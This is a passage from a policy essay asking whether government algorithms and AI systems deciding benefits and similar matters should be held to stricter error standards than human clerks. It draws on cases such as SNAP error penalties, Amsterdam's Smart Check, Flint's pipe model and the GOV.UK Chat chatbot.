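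Some of those people may no longer have qualified, so that fall isn't an error rate, but it suggests how much can depend on one definition. A clerk who had to treat every deposit as income would have refused the same applicants, though one of them might have explained to the clerk that the money was a loan. In January 2025, the High Court ruled that several of the regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case at the end of August 2026.

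In the United States, Medicare is testing WISeR, a system that uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments before patients receive them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the government in March 2026 for information about it. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) write in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that the records released so far show delays, denials of care and reports of patient harm. The group published over 800 more pages in October.

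The records come from an opponent of the programme, and complaints alone can't show how often it is wrong. The trial also requires advance approval for services that mostly didn't need it in traditional Medicare. A patient who waits weeks for treatment may blame AI for a delay that a human reviewer would have caused too. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval, Medicare would have to send some requests to human reviewers under the same rules and compare mistakes and waiting times.

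### How public bodies changed afterwards

A scandal can also change how officials behave. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants decided whether to follow a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert. In the second, the 904 participants, all members of the public, were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched an ethnic stereotype about the person being assessed. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference.

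The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. This time, the researchers found no sign that participants followed predictions more readily when they matched a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to bias in algorithms. That is plausible, but civil servants may always have been more careful than the members of the public in the earlier experiments, and the researchers had no results for civil servants from before the scandal.

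Other public bodies may respond to such failures by avoiding algorithms. After the backlash over exam grades, Britain's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, reviewed the models that England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used. According to Camden's *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash*, it found that the exam regulators had "worked with integrity" but had not fully explained the models' limits. Its report *Securing public confidence in algorithms* warned that a backlash now felt much more likely "regardless of how 'right' the algorithm may be".

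This fear influenced Amsterdam's decision. Earlier Dutch systems had failed, and the project manager said the Participation Council was afraid of another scandal. We would expect some of this from algorithmic transference, in which people who have seen one government algorithm fail expect others to fail too. But suspicion was also reasonable, because Rotterdam had suspended a welfare-fraud model after reporters found it biased against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers.

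### The errors that don't become scandals

These cases are a selected sample, known because something went badly wrong and a journalist, a court or a campaign group took an interest. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) covers harm from government risk profiling in nine countries, and the Pulitzer Center article cites a count of at least 11 US cases in which states used algorithms to distribute benefits, often with troubling results. Lists like these can show that automated systems have done serious damage, but not how often such systems fail or whether the staff they replaced did less harm.

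Human errors may also be harder to find. Software applies the same rule to everyone, so one bad rule can harm thousands of people in similar ways, and they can recognise each other's stories and sue together. A caseworker's mistakes are scattered over many years and many kinds of case. Amsterdam checked its caseworkers' decisions only because it needed a figure to compare with the model's, and found that they wrongly flagged some groups more than others. The Pulitzer Center's reporters note that governments rarely run this kind of check.

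In a normal year, exam markers give a different grade from the one a senior examiner would have given about as often as Ofqual's model missed the exact grade in testing. Yet 82% of people in the 2020 survey agreed that A levels in general are trusted. They may forgive markers' errors, but it is at least as likely that most of them don't know how often markers disagree. Normal exams also let students influence their grade on the day, which neither the model nor the teachers' estimates did.

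Human failures sometimes become scandals too. In 1984, a welfare office in the Netherlands cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a single mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there had secretly watched her home and recorded visits from a male friend. She won in court, and the case, which involved no computer, caused a national outcry about welfare investigations. It was probably easier to report than a large number of misread payslips because it had an identifiable victim and an obvious intrusion into her private life.

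These cases can't show whether the press gives machine errors more attention than equally harmful human ones. To test this, researchers would need a list of errors that doesn't depend on the news, such as decisions that a tribunal or an audit office has overturned. They could then match software errors with staff errors that harmed a similar number of people to a similar degree, and count the stories about each. This would be difficult because many agencies don't keep good records of their own staff's mistakes. Amsterdam promised to publish a report on bias among its caseworkers after it dropped Smart Check, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

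## Is a stricter standard for machines justified?

Amsterdam's model had failed to meet the city's own goals, so going back to caseworkers may have done residents little harm. Flint, Michigan, by contrast, had a machine-learning system that was very effective at predicting which water pipes were defective. In 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and returned to human judgement, which found defective pipes far less often. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) mentions the case as one sign of a growing wish to keep machines from making decisions.

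Flint illustrates the main argument against a double standard. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, refusing to use it until it makes even fewer leaves people to suffer mistakes it would have prevented. Suppose 10,000 people who qualify for a benefit apply each month. Clerks wrongly refuse 8% of them, and software would wrongly refuse 6%. If the public insists on an error rate of 4%, the office keeps its clerks, who wrongly refuse 200 more people a month than the software would. Nobody can tell which people the software would have spared, so those people have no particular reason to complain that the office didn't use it.

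Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that governments should always compare AI with human decision-making as it is. Officials forget things, get tired and have racial prejudices, and groups of them fall into groupthink. Their reasoning can also be as hard to inspect as a program's. An agency should therefore ask whether the software, even if imperfect, will work better than its officials.

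Poor performance by clerks isn't enough to justify automating a task. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), the authors' summary in The Regulatory Review, also requires a goal that officials can state precisely, relevant and up-to-date data, and evidence that the software improves on current practice. An agency that has never measured its clerks' errors can't defend a new system by pointing out that clerks make mistakes too.

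Comparing the software with clerks helps an agency decide whether to replace them, but not how good the software should be afterwards. Suppose a month of inexpensive work would cut the software's error rate from 6% to 4%. Keeping the clerks during that month would cause 200 avoidable refusals, but so would delaying the repair by a month. The agency should therefore introduce the software and also fix it. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues generally oppose double standards, but in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) they think a stricter standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

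### Do machines owe better explanations?

Zerilli and colleagues are mainly concerned with transparency. In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee said it was unacceptable to use an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system could produce a full explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this requirement might delay the use of neural networks, which learn their methods from data.

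Zerilli and colleagues reply that human decision-makers can't meet that standard either. People often invent reasons after the fact. A lender may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it, and a judge may decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to justify it. Nobody asks either of them to describe what happened in their brain. On this view, software should give the kind of reasons officials give, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. A claimant might learn that she would have qualified with £500 less in savings. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, letters that explained the individual case removed much of the penalty for automation.

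In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the argument named in the title, which assumes that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and that if so, we are mistaken to want more transparency from AI. The second assumption is doubtful even if the first is true. We may put up with officials who can't fully explain themselves because we can't change that. This is no reason to accept the same defect in software that an agency could improve.

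Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard on similar grounds. People can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than a brain's, so they bear more responsibility for what the program decides. Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. To prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which had malfunctioned. Saying that the plane's control system "believed" the plane was climbing explains little.

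They also argue that some systems' decisions have no humanlike reasons behind them. A neural network may recognise dogs by combining the colours of individual pixels in a way that matches no human concept. A simpler program can approximate the network's reasoning, but the approximation may be wrong.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument supports publishing and testing a system's design, but not requiring a lower error rate. They treat even the demand for greater transparency as a default that other considerations can override. Part of their argument also applies to human bureaucracies. An agency can't redesign its clerks' brains, but it does write their instructions. If it tells them to count every bank deposit as income, it is as responsible for the resulting wrong refusals as if it had put the rule into software.

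### When errors fall on the same people

A lower average error rate can leave some people worse off. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 eligible applicants have irregular earnings. The software wrongly refuses 300 of them and 300 of the other 9,000, which gives the same 6% overall. If clerks wrongly refuse 8% of every group, the software raises the risk of wrongful refusal to 30% for people with irregular earnings and lowers it to about 3% for everyone else.

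*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) studies a more extreme version of this problem, in which software keeps rejecting the same person. Creel and Hellman argue that an employer's single arbitrary rejection usually isn't a moral wrong. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. If most employers use the same screening tool, she may have nowhere else to try. Competing tools can also reject her if their developers trained them on the same data.

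Creel and Hellman's cases come from private hiring and lending, and only part of their argument applies to a benefits office. A claimant has a legal right to the benefit, so even one arbitrary refusal wrongs her. But repeated rejection is at least as serious for her as for a job applicant, because no other agency can pay the benefit.

Software that makes fewer errors than clerks can still wrongly refuse more people repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 eligible claimants are each reviewed twice, a year apart. Clerks wrongly refuse 10% each time, and a mistake in the first review doesn't make one in the second more likely, so they refuse about 1% (0.1 × 0.1), or 10 people, both times. Software wrongly refuses only 5%, but they are the same people each time, so it refuses 50 people both times.

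| Who reviews the 1,000 claims | People refused once | People refused twice | Wrong refusals in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks both times | 180 | 10 | 200 |
| Software both times | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Software, then a clerk | 140 | 5 | 150 |

The software makes half as many mistakes as the clerks and harms far fewer people, but five times as many people are wrongly refused twice. If a second refusal does no more damage than the first, the software is clearly better. But someone who gets by on savings after one refusal may lose her home after another. By these figures, the clerks do less harm overall if being refused twice is more than 4.5 times as bad as being refused once.

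The concern about repeated errors is mainly a reason for an independent second review, rather than for a lower error rate for software. Software that always repeats its mistakes would need an error rate of 1% to wrongly refuse no more people twice than the clerks do. But the office could get a better result by having a clerk do the second review. If the clerk's errors are unrelated to the software's, only 5 people are wrongly refused twice, even though the software still gets 5% of cases wrong.

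Creel and Hellman propose a similar remedy that doesn't require a human. Several models may be about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, so an employer could pick one at random for each decision. They write that any remaining errors should be "distributed rather than concentrated". A benefits office would struggle to justify choosing a model at random for first decisions, because claimants in the same position expect the same treatment. But it could send refused claims to a different model.

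Compensation also makes sense if the office keeps the software because it is more accurate overall, since most claimants then gain from a system whose mistakes fall on a few. The office could at least pay those few the benefit they missed and compensate them for the debts and late fees its refusals caused. It could also use one successful appeal to find everyone else affected by the same error, which is much harder when clerks have made unrelated mistakes.

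But clerks' mistakes can also be related. Clerks may work from the same faulty manual, and a second clerk may read the first one's notes and repeat the error. If clerks always refused the same 10% of eligible claimants, they would refuse 100 people twice, double the software's figure. The example is an argument against any office that repeats its mistakes, whether or not it uses a computer.

Another concern is scale, because a single program can affect millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's ruling can too, and that standards should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides. They are right that scale alone doesn't make each mistake worse. At a 5% error rate, a million decisions include 50,000 errors whether one program or a thousand clerks make them. But a faulty update can affect every claim overnight, while a careless clerk affects only her own cases.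 That is a reason to introduce software gradually and be able to switch it off quickly, though a new national instruction to clerks would call for similar caution.

### Decisions that nobody can explain or correct

A second review helps only if the reviewer can discover what went wrong. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) uses American lawsuits to show how difficult this can be. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas visited disabled people and set their hours of home care with the help of a 286-question survey. The state then gave the decision to the algorithm that cut Tammy Dobbs's care. Because one amputee was missing a foot, the algorithm recorded that person as having no foot problems.

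Officials admitted they didn't know how the system worked. When the algorithm's author checked one plaintiff's case by hand in court, he found a mistake that nobody at the agency had noticed. A federal judge barred the state from automating these decisions until it could explain them.

Idaho's health agency refused to explain its home-care budgets because it considered the tool used to set them a trade secret. Under questioning, employees each said someone else was responsible. The court found that more than 18% of the records behind the tool contained incomplete or unbelievable information. It urged regular testing for accuracy and said the agency needed a strong appeals process to correct "the inevitable errors".

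Calo and Citron argue that such failures weaken the case for having agencies at all. Legislatures give agencies power because officials have expertise and can respond flexibly to individual cases. An agency that can't understand or control its own software has given up both. They think agencies should adopt automation only where it strengthens those qualities.

The cases come from lawsuits, so they can't show how often automated systems do worse than the staff they replace. Relying on expertise also faces a philosophical objection. MINT Lab's *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* summarises Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt's argument that much work on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with public acceptance or with other values, including accuracy and expertise. If they are right, an agency that fully understood its software might still lack the right to use it, for example because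 no elected body had authorised it.

Private control can make a system harder to challenge. A Houston school district used a company's algorithm to score teachers and considered the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. The district had never checked the system, and teachers couldn't reproduce their scores to dispute them. A court held that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. But Idaho's agency built its own tool and kept it just as secret, so public ownership alone doesn't solve the problem. A contract that lets auditors and claimants examine the system would help more.

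Zerilli and colleagues doubt that the difficulty of holding a machine to account justifies a stricter standard. They argue that people need the threat of dismissal or disgrace because they have motives to act wrongly, whereas software has none. But the people who buy the software do have such motives. Arkansas adopted its algorithm hoping to save money, and an agency that saves money by wrongly cutting care has little reason to look for the errors. It is therefore sensible to make a named official answer for the system.

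Most of these criticisms would also apply to a human bureaucracy that followed a secret formula. A clerk who has to apply a table she can't explain or depart from gives a claimant no more explanation or flexibility than the Arkansas software did. But she can notice an absurd result and ask her manager about it.

This requires the agency to explain its decisions and correct its mistakes, but it doesn't require software to have a lower error rate than clerks. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends that agencies send short letters giving their reasons in plain language and have an impartial reviewer take a second look. If the claimant wins, the agency should fix the rule as well as the individual result.

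### A right to a human decision

Some legal systems go further and limit decisions made by machines alone. With some exceptions, the EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court held that a risk score can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

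Huq considers four grounds for a general right to a human decision. Machines might be less accurate across the population. People might lose the chance to take part and give their reasons. They might not receive individual consideration or a reasoned judgement. And automation might cause wider harm, for example by affecting who holds power. Huq concludes that none of these grounds justifies a general right.

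Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if its predictions match actual rates, so that about 20 in every 100 people given a 20% risk go on to do what the score predicts. Huq's version also includes fair procedure, privacy and equal treatment. It guarantees a decision by a system that works properly, though not necessarily a correct one. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese takes Huq to be asking for better decisions whether humans or machines make them. On that reading, someone whose claim goes to a badly trained clerk has the same complaint as someone whose claim goes to bad software.

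Huq does rule out machines for ethical judgements and for decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict. A machine shouldn't evaluate employees, for instance, if no measure tracks how well they do their jobs. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, are warier still. They think it is far too optimistic to expect machines to improve decisions about people just because human decisions are often awful, since such decisions involve moral considerations that machines aren't ready to handle. These concerns could justify reserving some decisions for humans, but they give no reason to demand fewer errors from software that only reads payslips than from an official who does the same.

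In an essay for Psyche, Huq warns that appeals to human reviewers can increase errors. If mostly wealthy parents appeal their children's low grades, and those grades were right, reviewers may raise them by mistake. Huq therefore wants reviews to examine how the whole system performs as well as individual complaints. An agency could also recheck a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed.

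### What the public can reasonably demand

These arguments give people good reason to want more than accuracy from government software. Claimants can reasonably insist on an explanation they can use, a reviewer who doesn't simply accept the computer's answer, and an official who is responsible for the result. They can also object to a secret system even if it makes few mistakes, because they can't check whether it got their own case wrong.

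It is also sometimes reasonable to expect one system's failure to recur in another. Calo and Citron report that New York kept using the algorithm at issue in the Arkansas lawsuits, so a New Yorker who read about Arkansas had good reason to worry, but much less reason to distrust an unrelated program that checks unemployment claims. Algorithmic transference is a mistake when people assume two systems share a fault merely because both are algorithms.

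In one respect, the public may be too lenient. Dutch respondents held a public body less responsible for discrimination when an outside developer had built the algorithm. But the agency still chose the system and used it on people who had no choice. If buying software leaves an agency less able to explain its decisions, the agency is responsible for that failure too.

The arguments for a stricter standard don't justify judging a misread payslip more harshly because software misread it, if a clerk's mistake would have been equally likely, equally hard to correct and no less likely to happen again. They also don't justify demanding perfection, or the accuracy of the best official when most claimants now get an average one. They rarely justify returning decisions to people who make more mistakes. If Flint's residents wanted to know why the city was digging up one street and not another, or wanted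 someone to check their own pipes, the city could have offered explanations and inspections and kept the tool.

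## How should a public body set an acceptable error rate?

A system that wrongly refuses 5% of eligible claimants would do better than an office whose staff wrongly refuse 8%, but worse than one whose staff wrongly refuse 2%. An agency therefore needs to know its own staff's error rate before it can say how accurate a system must be. Many agencies already publish error figures, but most of those figures measure something slightly different from that rate.

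### What official error figures count

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits and pensions to about 24 million people, and each year a specialist team rechecks a sample of claims. According to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the department overpaid 3.2% of the £308.6 billion it spent in the year to March 2026 and underpaid 0.4%.

Staff caused only a small part of the overpayment. Overpayments due to fraud were 2.2% of spending, those due to claimants' honest mistakes were 0.6% and those due to "official error" were 0.4%. Official error means that a public body acted late, failed to act or assessed a claim wrongly, and nobody outside it materially contributed. The underpayment figure covers only official error, because the department separately reports underpayments caused by claimants' mistakes.

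SNAP, the largest food aid programme in the United States, helped nearly 42 million people a month in 2024. States decide who qualifies and how much they receive. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the payment error rate at 10.62% of benefit spending for the 2025 fiscal year. That figure adds overpayments to underpayments and excludes monthly errors of $57 or less. Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) explains that the rate combines recipients' fraud, recipients' honest mistakes and state agencies' mistakes, so it isn't a fraud rate. A survey of those agencies, reported in OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026), suggests that recipients and agencies each cause about half of the errors.

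| Share of benefit spending | Overpaid | Underpaid | Staff's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DWP benefits, 2025–26 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% overpaid, 0.4% underpaid |
| Universal Credit only, 2025–26 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% overpaid, 0.4% underpaid |
| SNAP, 2025 | 9.28% | 1.33% | Perhaps half of all errors |

The SNAP split comes from *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the recent cuts to the programme. Britain's overall error rate is much lower than SNAP's partly because almost half of DWP's spending goes on the State Pension, which is easier to pay correctly. Universal Credit, which like SNAP depends on people's changing incomes, has a total error rate close to SNAP's.

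The right baseline depends on what the new system will do. If it will only read payslips that claimants have sent in, the agency should compare its errors with staff errors, since staff aren't to blame for payslips they never received. If it will look for undeclared income, the agency should also count the fraud and claimant error that staff now miss.

How a public body defines an error can affect its reported error rate as much as how well it performs. DWP leaves some overpayments of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, out of its main figure because it wouldn't expect those claimants to know that they should have reported a change. The excluded cases came to 3.6% of spending on the benefit, compared with 2.3% in the main figure. The rate also depends on whether it measures claims or money. About 7 in 100 State Pension claims were wrong, but the mistakes came to only about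 0.5% of the money.

These figures don't measure wrongful refusals. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service separately measures errors in decisions to refuse, suspend or end SNAP benefits. Its *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a national rate of 44.5% for 2023, but this includes late letters, unclear notices and other procedural faults. The decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases.

### A numerical standard for human administration

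In July 2025, Congress attached a large financial penalty to SNAP's payment error rate. The federal government had always paid the full cost of benefits. From October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost: 5% if its rate is below 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% above that. On the 2025 figures, 35 states would have to pay.

The standard applies whether a state uses people or software, but people still do much of the work. It is strict enough that typical performance would have led to a penalty even before the pandemic, since AEI's *SNAP's new cost share requirement is a blunt but necessary tool* gives an average error rate of 6.6% for 2017 to 2019. Legislators, at least, set demanding error limits for work done by people as well as by machines.

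The case for the policy is reasonable. States have been handing out federal money, so their mistakes have cost them relatively little, and the USDA presents the change as a real consequence for mismanagement. But Congress's design shows several risks for anyone setting an error limit for software.

Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, point out that each state's error rate is measured from a small sample of cases. The typical margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points either way, while the middle penalty bands are only 2 points wide. A state measured at 8.5% may really be no worse than one measured at 7.1%, yet it would pay twice the share. An older system of SNAP fines, still in force, allows for this by penalising a state only if the bottom of its margin of error is more than 5% above the national rate two years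 in a row.

Another problem is that the law temporarily exempts states with error rates of about 13.3% or more. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year and may now owe around $100 million, while Alaska, at 23.15%, will pay nothing in the first year.

The most serious flaw is that wrongful refusals don't count towards the rate. An official who can't tell whether an applicant qualifies therefore risks raising her state's error rate only if she approves the claim. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making SNAP harder to get, and that the number of recipients has fallen by more than 4.5 million. The same law also narrowed eligibility, so that figure can't be used to tell how many people lost benefits they were entitled to. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, notes that Congress had already abolished bonuses for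 states that performed well.

A state can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In 2025 the payment error rate was 8.81% in Arkansas and 12.49% in Massachusetts, so the law treats Arkansas as the better administrator. But in the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, which covers refusals and terminations in 2024, 61% of Arkansas's cases contained a fault, compared with 21% in Massachusetts. The gap is large enough to matter, even though the years differ and many of the faults were procedural.

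A state that judged new software only by its payment errors would likewise have an incentive to choose a system that refuses every doubtful claim.

Setting separate limits for different kinds of error would help. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* lists goals of no more than 6% for payment errors, no more than 1% for wrongful refusals, and 95% of applications processed on time. But the state's payment error rate that year was 16.81%. If the state held new software to the 6% goal, it would have to reject a system that halved its payment error rate.

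### Weighing wrongful refusals against wrongful payments

A public body that sets a separate limit for each kind of error must still decide what to do when a system is better than staff on one kind and worse on the other. Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, 80,000 of them from eligible people. Staff wrongly refuse 8% of the eligible claimants and wrongly pay 10% of the ineligible ones. A proposed system would wrongly refuse 5% and wrongly pay 15%.

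| | Staff | System |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 6,400 | 4,000 |
| Wrongful payments | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| All errors | 8,400 | 7,000 |
| Total if each wrongful refusal counts as three | 21,200 | 15,000 |
| Total if each wrongful payment counts as three | 12,400 | 13,000 |

The system makes fewer mistakes, and it wins easily if wrongful refusals matter more. If wrongful payments matter three times as much, staff win narrowly. In general, the total harm *H* from errors is

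*H* = *N* × [*q* × *r* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *w* × *b*]

where *N* is the number of claims and *q* the share from eligible people. The office wrongly refuses a share *r* of eligible claimants and wrongly pays a share *w* of the others. The weights *a* and *b* say how bad one wrongful refusal and one wrongful payment are.

The office can choose between the system and its staff without agreeing on exactly how bad each kind of error is. The system would wrongly refuse 2,400 fewer people than staff and wrongly pay 1,000 more, so staff do less harm only if a wrongful payment is more than 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. People who would never agree on an exact ratio may still agree on whether it is above or below 2.4.

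A public body can also use the formula to set the acceptable error rate. If a wrongful refusal counts as three units of harm and a wrongful payment as one, staff cause 21,200 units. The system's wrongful payments cause 3,000 units, so it could wrongly refuse about 6,070 people, or 7.6% of eligible claimants, before it caused as much harm as staff. If the weights are reversed, the limit falls to 4.25%, which the system's 5% rate would exceed.

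That limit applies only to this office. If both kinds of error count equally, the system does better than the staff as long as more than 62.5% of claimants are eligible. In an office where only half are eligible, it would make 10,000 errors to the staff's 9,000, even though its error rate for each type of claimant would be unchanged. An agency therefore can't simply copy another's error limit or assume that a supplier's test results will hold for its own applicants.

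The office also has to put the right rates into the formula. The USDA's 17% is the share of refusals and terminations that were wrong, not the share of eligible people who were wrongly refused or cut off. In the example, staff refuse only 8% of eligible claimants, but 26% of their refusals (6,400 of 24,400) are wrong. To find *r* and *w*, the office has to recheck random samples of both approvals and refusals. It should also work out the total separately for different groups of claimants, since a good average can hide errors that repeatedly affect the same people.

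How much weight to give each type of error is a political decision, but facts can inform it. Someone wrongly refused a benefit may be unable to pay rent. Wrongful payments cost taxpayers money, and DWP and local councils recovered only about £1.2 billion last year, against £9.9 billion overpaid. Overpayments can also hurt claimants, who may have to repay money they have already spent. The Congressional Research Service notes that a SNAP household usually has to repay an overpayment even if the agency made the mistake, and states set out to collect $85 million of such debts in 2021.

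The SNAP penalties effectively give wrongful refusals zero weight. On that basis, the staff in the example do better than the system, with a score of 2,000 against 3,000, and an office that refused everybody would have a perfect score. Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026) lean the other way in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*. They argue that a system has failed if it catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off eligible people. Taken literally, that would rule out human staff too, because they also cut off eligible people. It makes more sense to ask whether the system cuts off more of them than staff do, and what anyone gains in return.

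Ministers or legislators should publish the weights given to each type of error before the agency tests the system. Otherwise, supporters and opponents of the system can look at the results and pick weights that favour their side. The weights must also be the same for staff and software. If a misread payslip counts for more when software misreads it, the agency is holding software to a stricter standard than staff.

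### When public reaction belongs in the sum

So far the calculation ignores people's reaction to the system, which can do harm if it stops eligible people from applying. Someone who stays away loses the same benefit as someone wrongly refused, so it is fair to count the two equally. With refusals weighted at three, the system in the example is 6,200 units better than staff. It would lose that advantage if about 2,070 eligible people, or 2.6% of the total, stopped applying because of it.

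The office should count only people who would have applied to a human. Many eligible people never apply. Sidhu and Merluzzi cite an estimate that eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. A simpler automated service could attract some of them. Surveys asking people whether they would apply are a poor guide to this, so it would be better to introduce the system in some areas first and compare applications there with applications elsewhere.

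Distrust can also lead to protests, court cases and a cancelled project. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that systems that perform well but lack legitimacy can meet resistance and paralyse an agency. These consequences matter too, though they are much harder to predict.

But an agency that counts every bad reaction as a harm lets prejudice influence its decisions. Imagine that residents avoid a benefits office because most of its clerks are immigrants. The fall in applications would do harm, yet few people would accept it as a reason to dismiss the clerks. Software can't suffer an injustice as the clerks would, but giving in to a groundless dislike of it would still harm the 2,400 additional people whom staff would wrongly refuse in the earlier example.

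The office can avoid much of this problem by counting what people do and not how much they disapprove. It should count an eligible person who doesn't apply, because that person loses the benefit. A taxpayer who dislikes automated benefits but never has to deal with them can vote against the policy, but the office shouldn't include his dislike when it adds up the harm from errors. If it already gives wrongful refusals a heavy weight because of the distress they cause, it also shouldn't count anger about them as a separate harm.

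Even if applications really do fall, the office may not have to give up the system. If people stay away because they can't understand the system's letters, the office can write clearer ones. If some still don't trust it, the office could let them ask for a clerk. Those who chose a clerk would face an 8% risk of wrongful refusal instead of 5%, but that would be their choice, and everyone else would keep the more accurate service.

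### What the rules require

The main rules on government AI require agencies to consider accuracy but let them choose the acceptable error rate. The EU's AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, and requires such systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". Developers must state that level in the instructions and test the system against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance. The Act doesn't set those thresholds or require a comparison with human officials. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027.

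In a 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to monitor AI that affects people's rights and to offer human consideration and remedies after an adverse decision. The April 2025 replacement, M-25-21, requires testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal for "high-impact" AI. Neither memorandum sets a maximum error rate or requires agencies to measure staff errors on the same task.

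Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact, with stricter duties at the higher levels. Departments must test for unintended bias, monitor results, offer a way to challenge decisions and publish information on how effective a system is. The directive sets no accuracy figure and doesn't require a human baseline.

Congress has set a precise limit on errors in a food aid system that people largely run, but the rules written for AI contain no such number. A single limit would be hard to write into rules this broad, since they cover everything from permit forms to police work. But a law could require each agency to choose its own limit, explain it and publish it beside the staff's error rate.

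### GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) held back its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, until it was more accurate. The chatbot answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services using guidance on the government's website. In late 2023, GDS invited 1,000 people to try an early version, and nearly 70% of those who answered a survey found it useful. But GDS concluded in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that the chatbot's answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK, and that it had sometimes presented false information as fact.

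The Government Digital Service (GDS) kept working on GOV.UK Chat for two more years. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria that the team used, including whether answers stuck to official guidance, were factually correct and were complete. Each new version had to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). GDS released the chatbot quietly in its app in March 2026 and launched it officially in May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot performed as well with its first 7,800 users as it had in the latest pilot.

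GDS's accuracy test was demanding. Assessors accepted an answer only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. But a chatbot can also become more accurate by answering fewer questions, so a public body needs to measure both the accuracy of its answers and the share of questions it answers. GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers were accurate, about 79 in every 100 in-scope questions got a fully accurate answer.

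GDS hasn't published the pass mark. Outsiders know that the first version failed and that 90% was good enough, but not whether 85% would have been. They also can't compare the chatbot with people. The official record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, says that no comparable process existed before, though government helplines take more than 100,000 calls a day, many of them presumably about the same subjects. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, an opinion piece by a consultancy, quotes Ian Murray, then the minister responsible, as calling the chatbot "much more accurate than the human context". GDS's posts about the pilots and launch don't give an error rate for helpline staff to support that. The consultancy also makes the fair point that an adviser can ask about a caller's circumstances or pass the call to a specialist, so a proper comparison would cover the whole service, not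 just single answers.

An average of 90% also shows little about which answers are wrong. When the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tried the chatbot on common tax questions in May 2026, the chatbot said that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, when in fact a large bill is possible. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports lower accuracy than GDS had found, though from a much smaller set of questions, all about tax. The Open Data Institute (ODI) similarly found that other AI models answered citizens' questions accurately in general, but with a "long tail" of seriously wrong answers. GDS could set a stricter error limit for questions where a mistake could cost someone thousands of pounds than for questions about how to renew a driving licence.

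Public bodies shouldn't apply GOV.UK Chat's 90% figure to benefit decisions. GOV.UK Chat doesn't decide anything, and users can check each answer against the official guidance it links to. A claimant who is refused a benefit can't reverse the decision by checking the guidance.

### Monitoring, stopping and putting mistakes right

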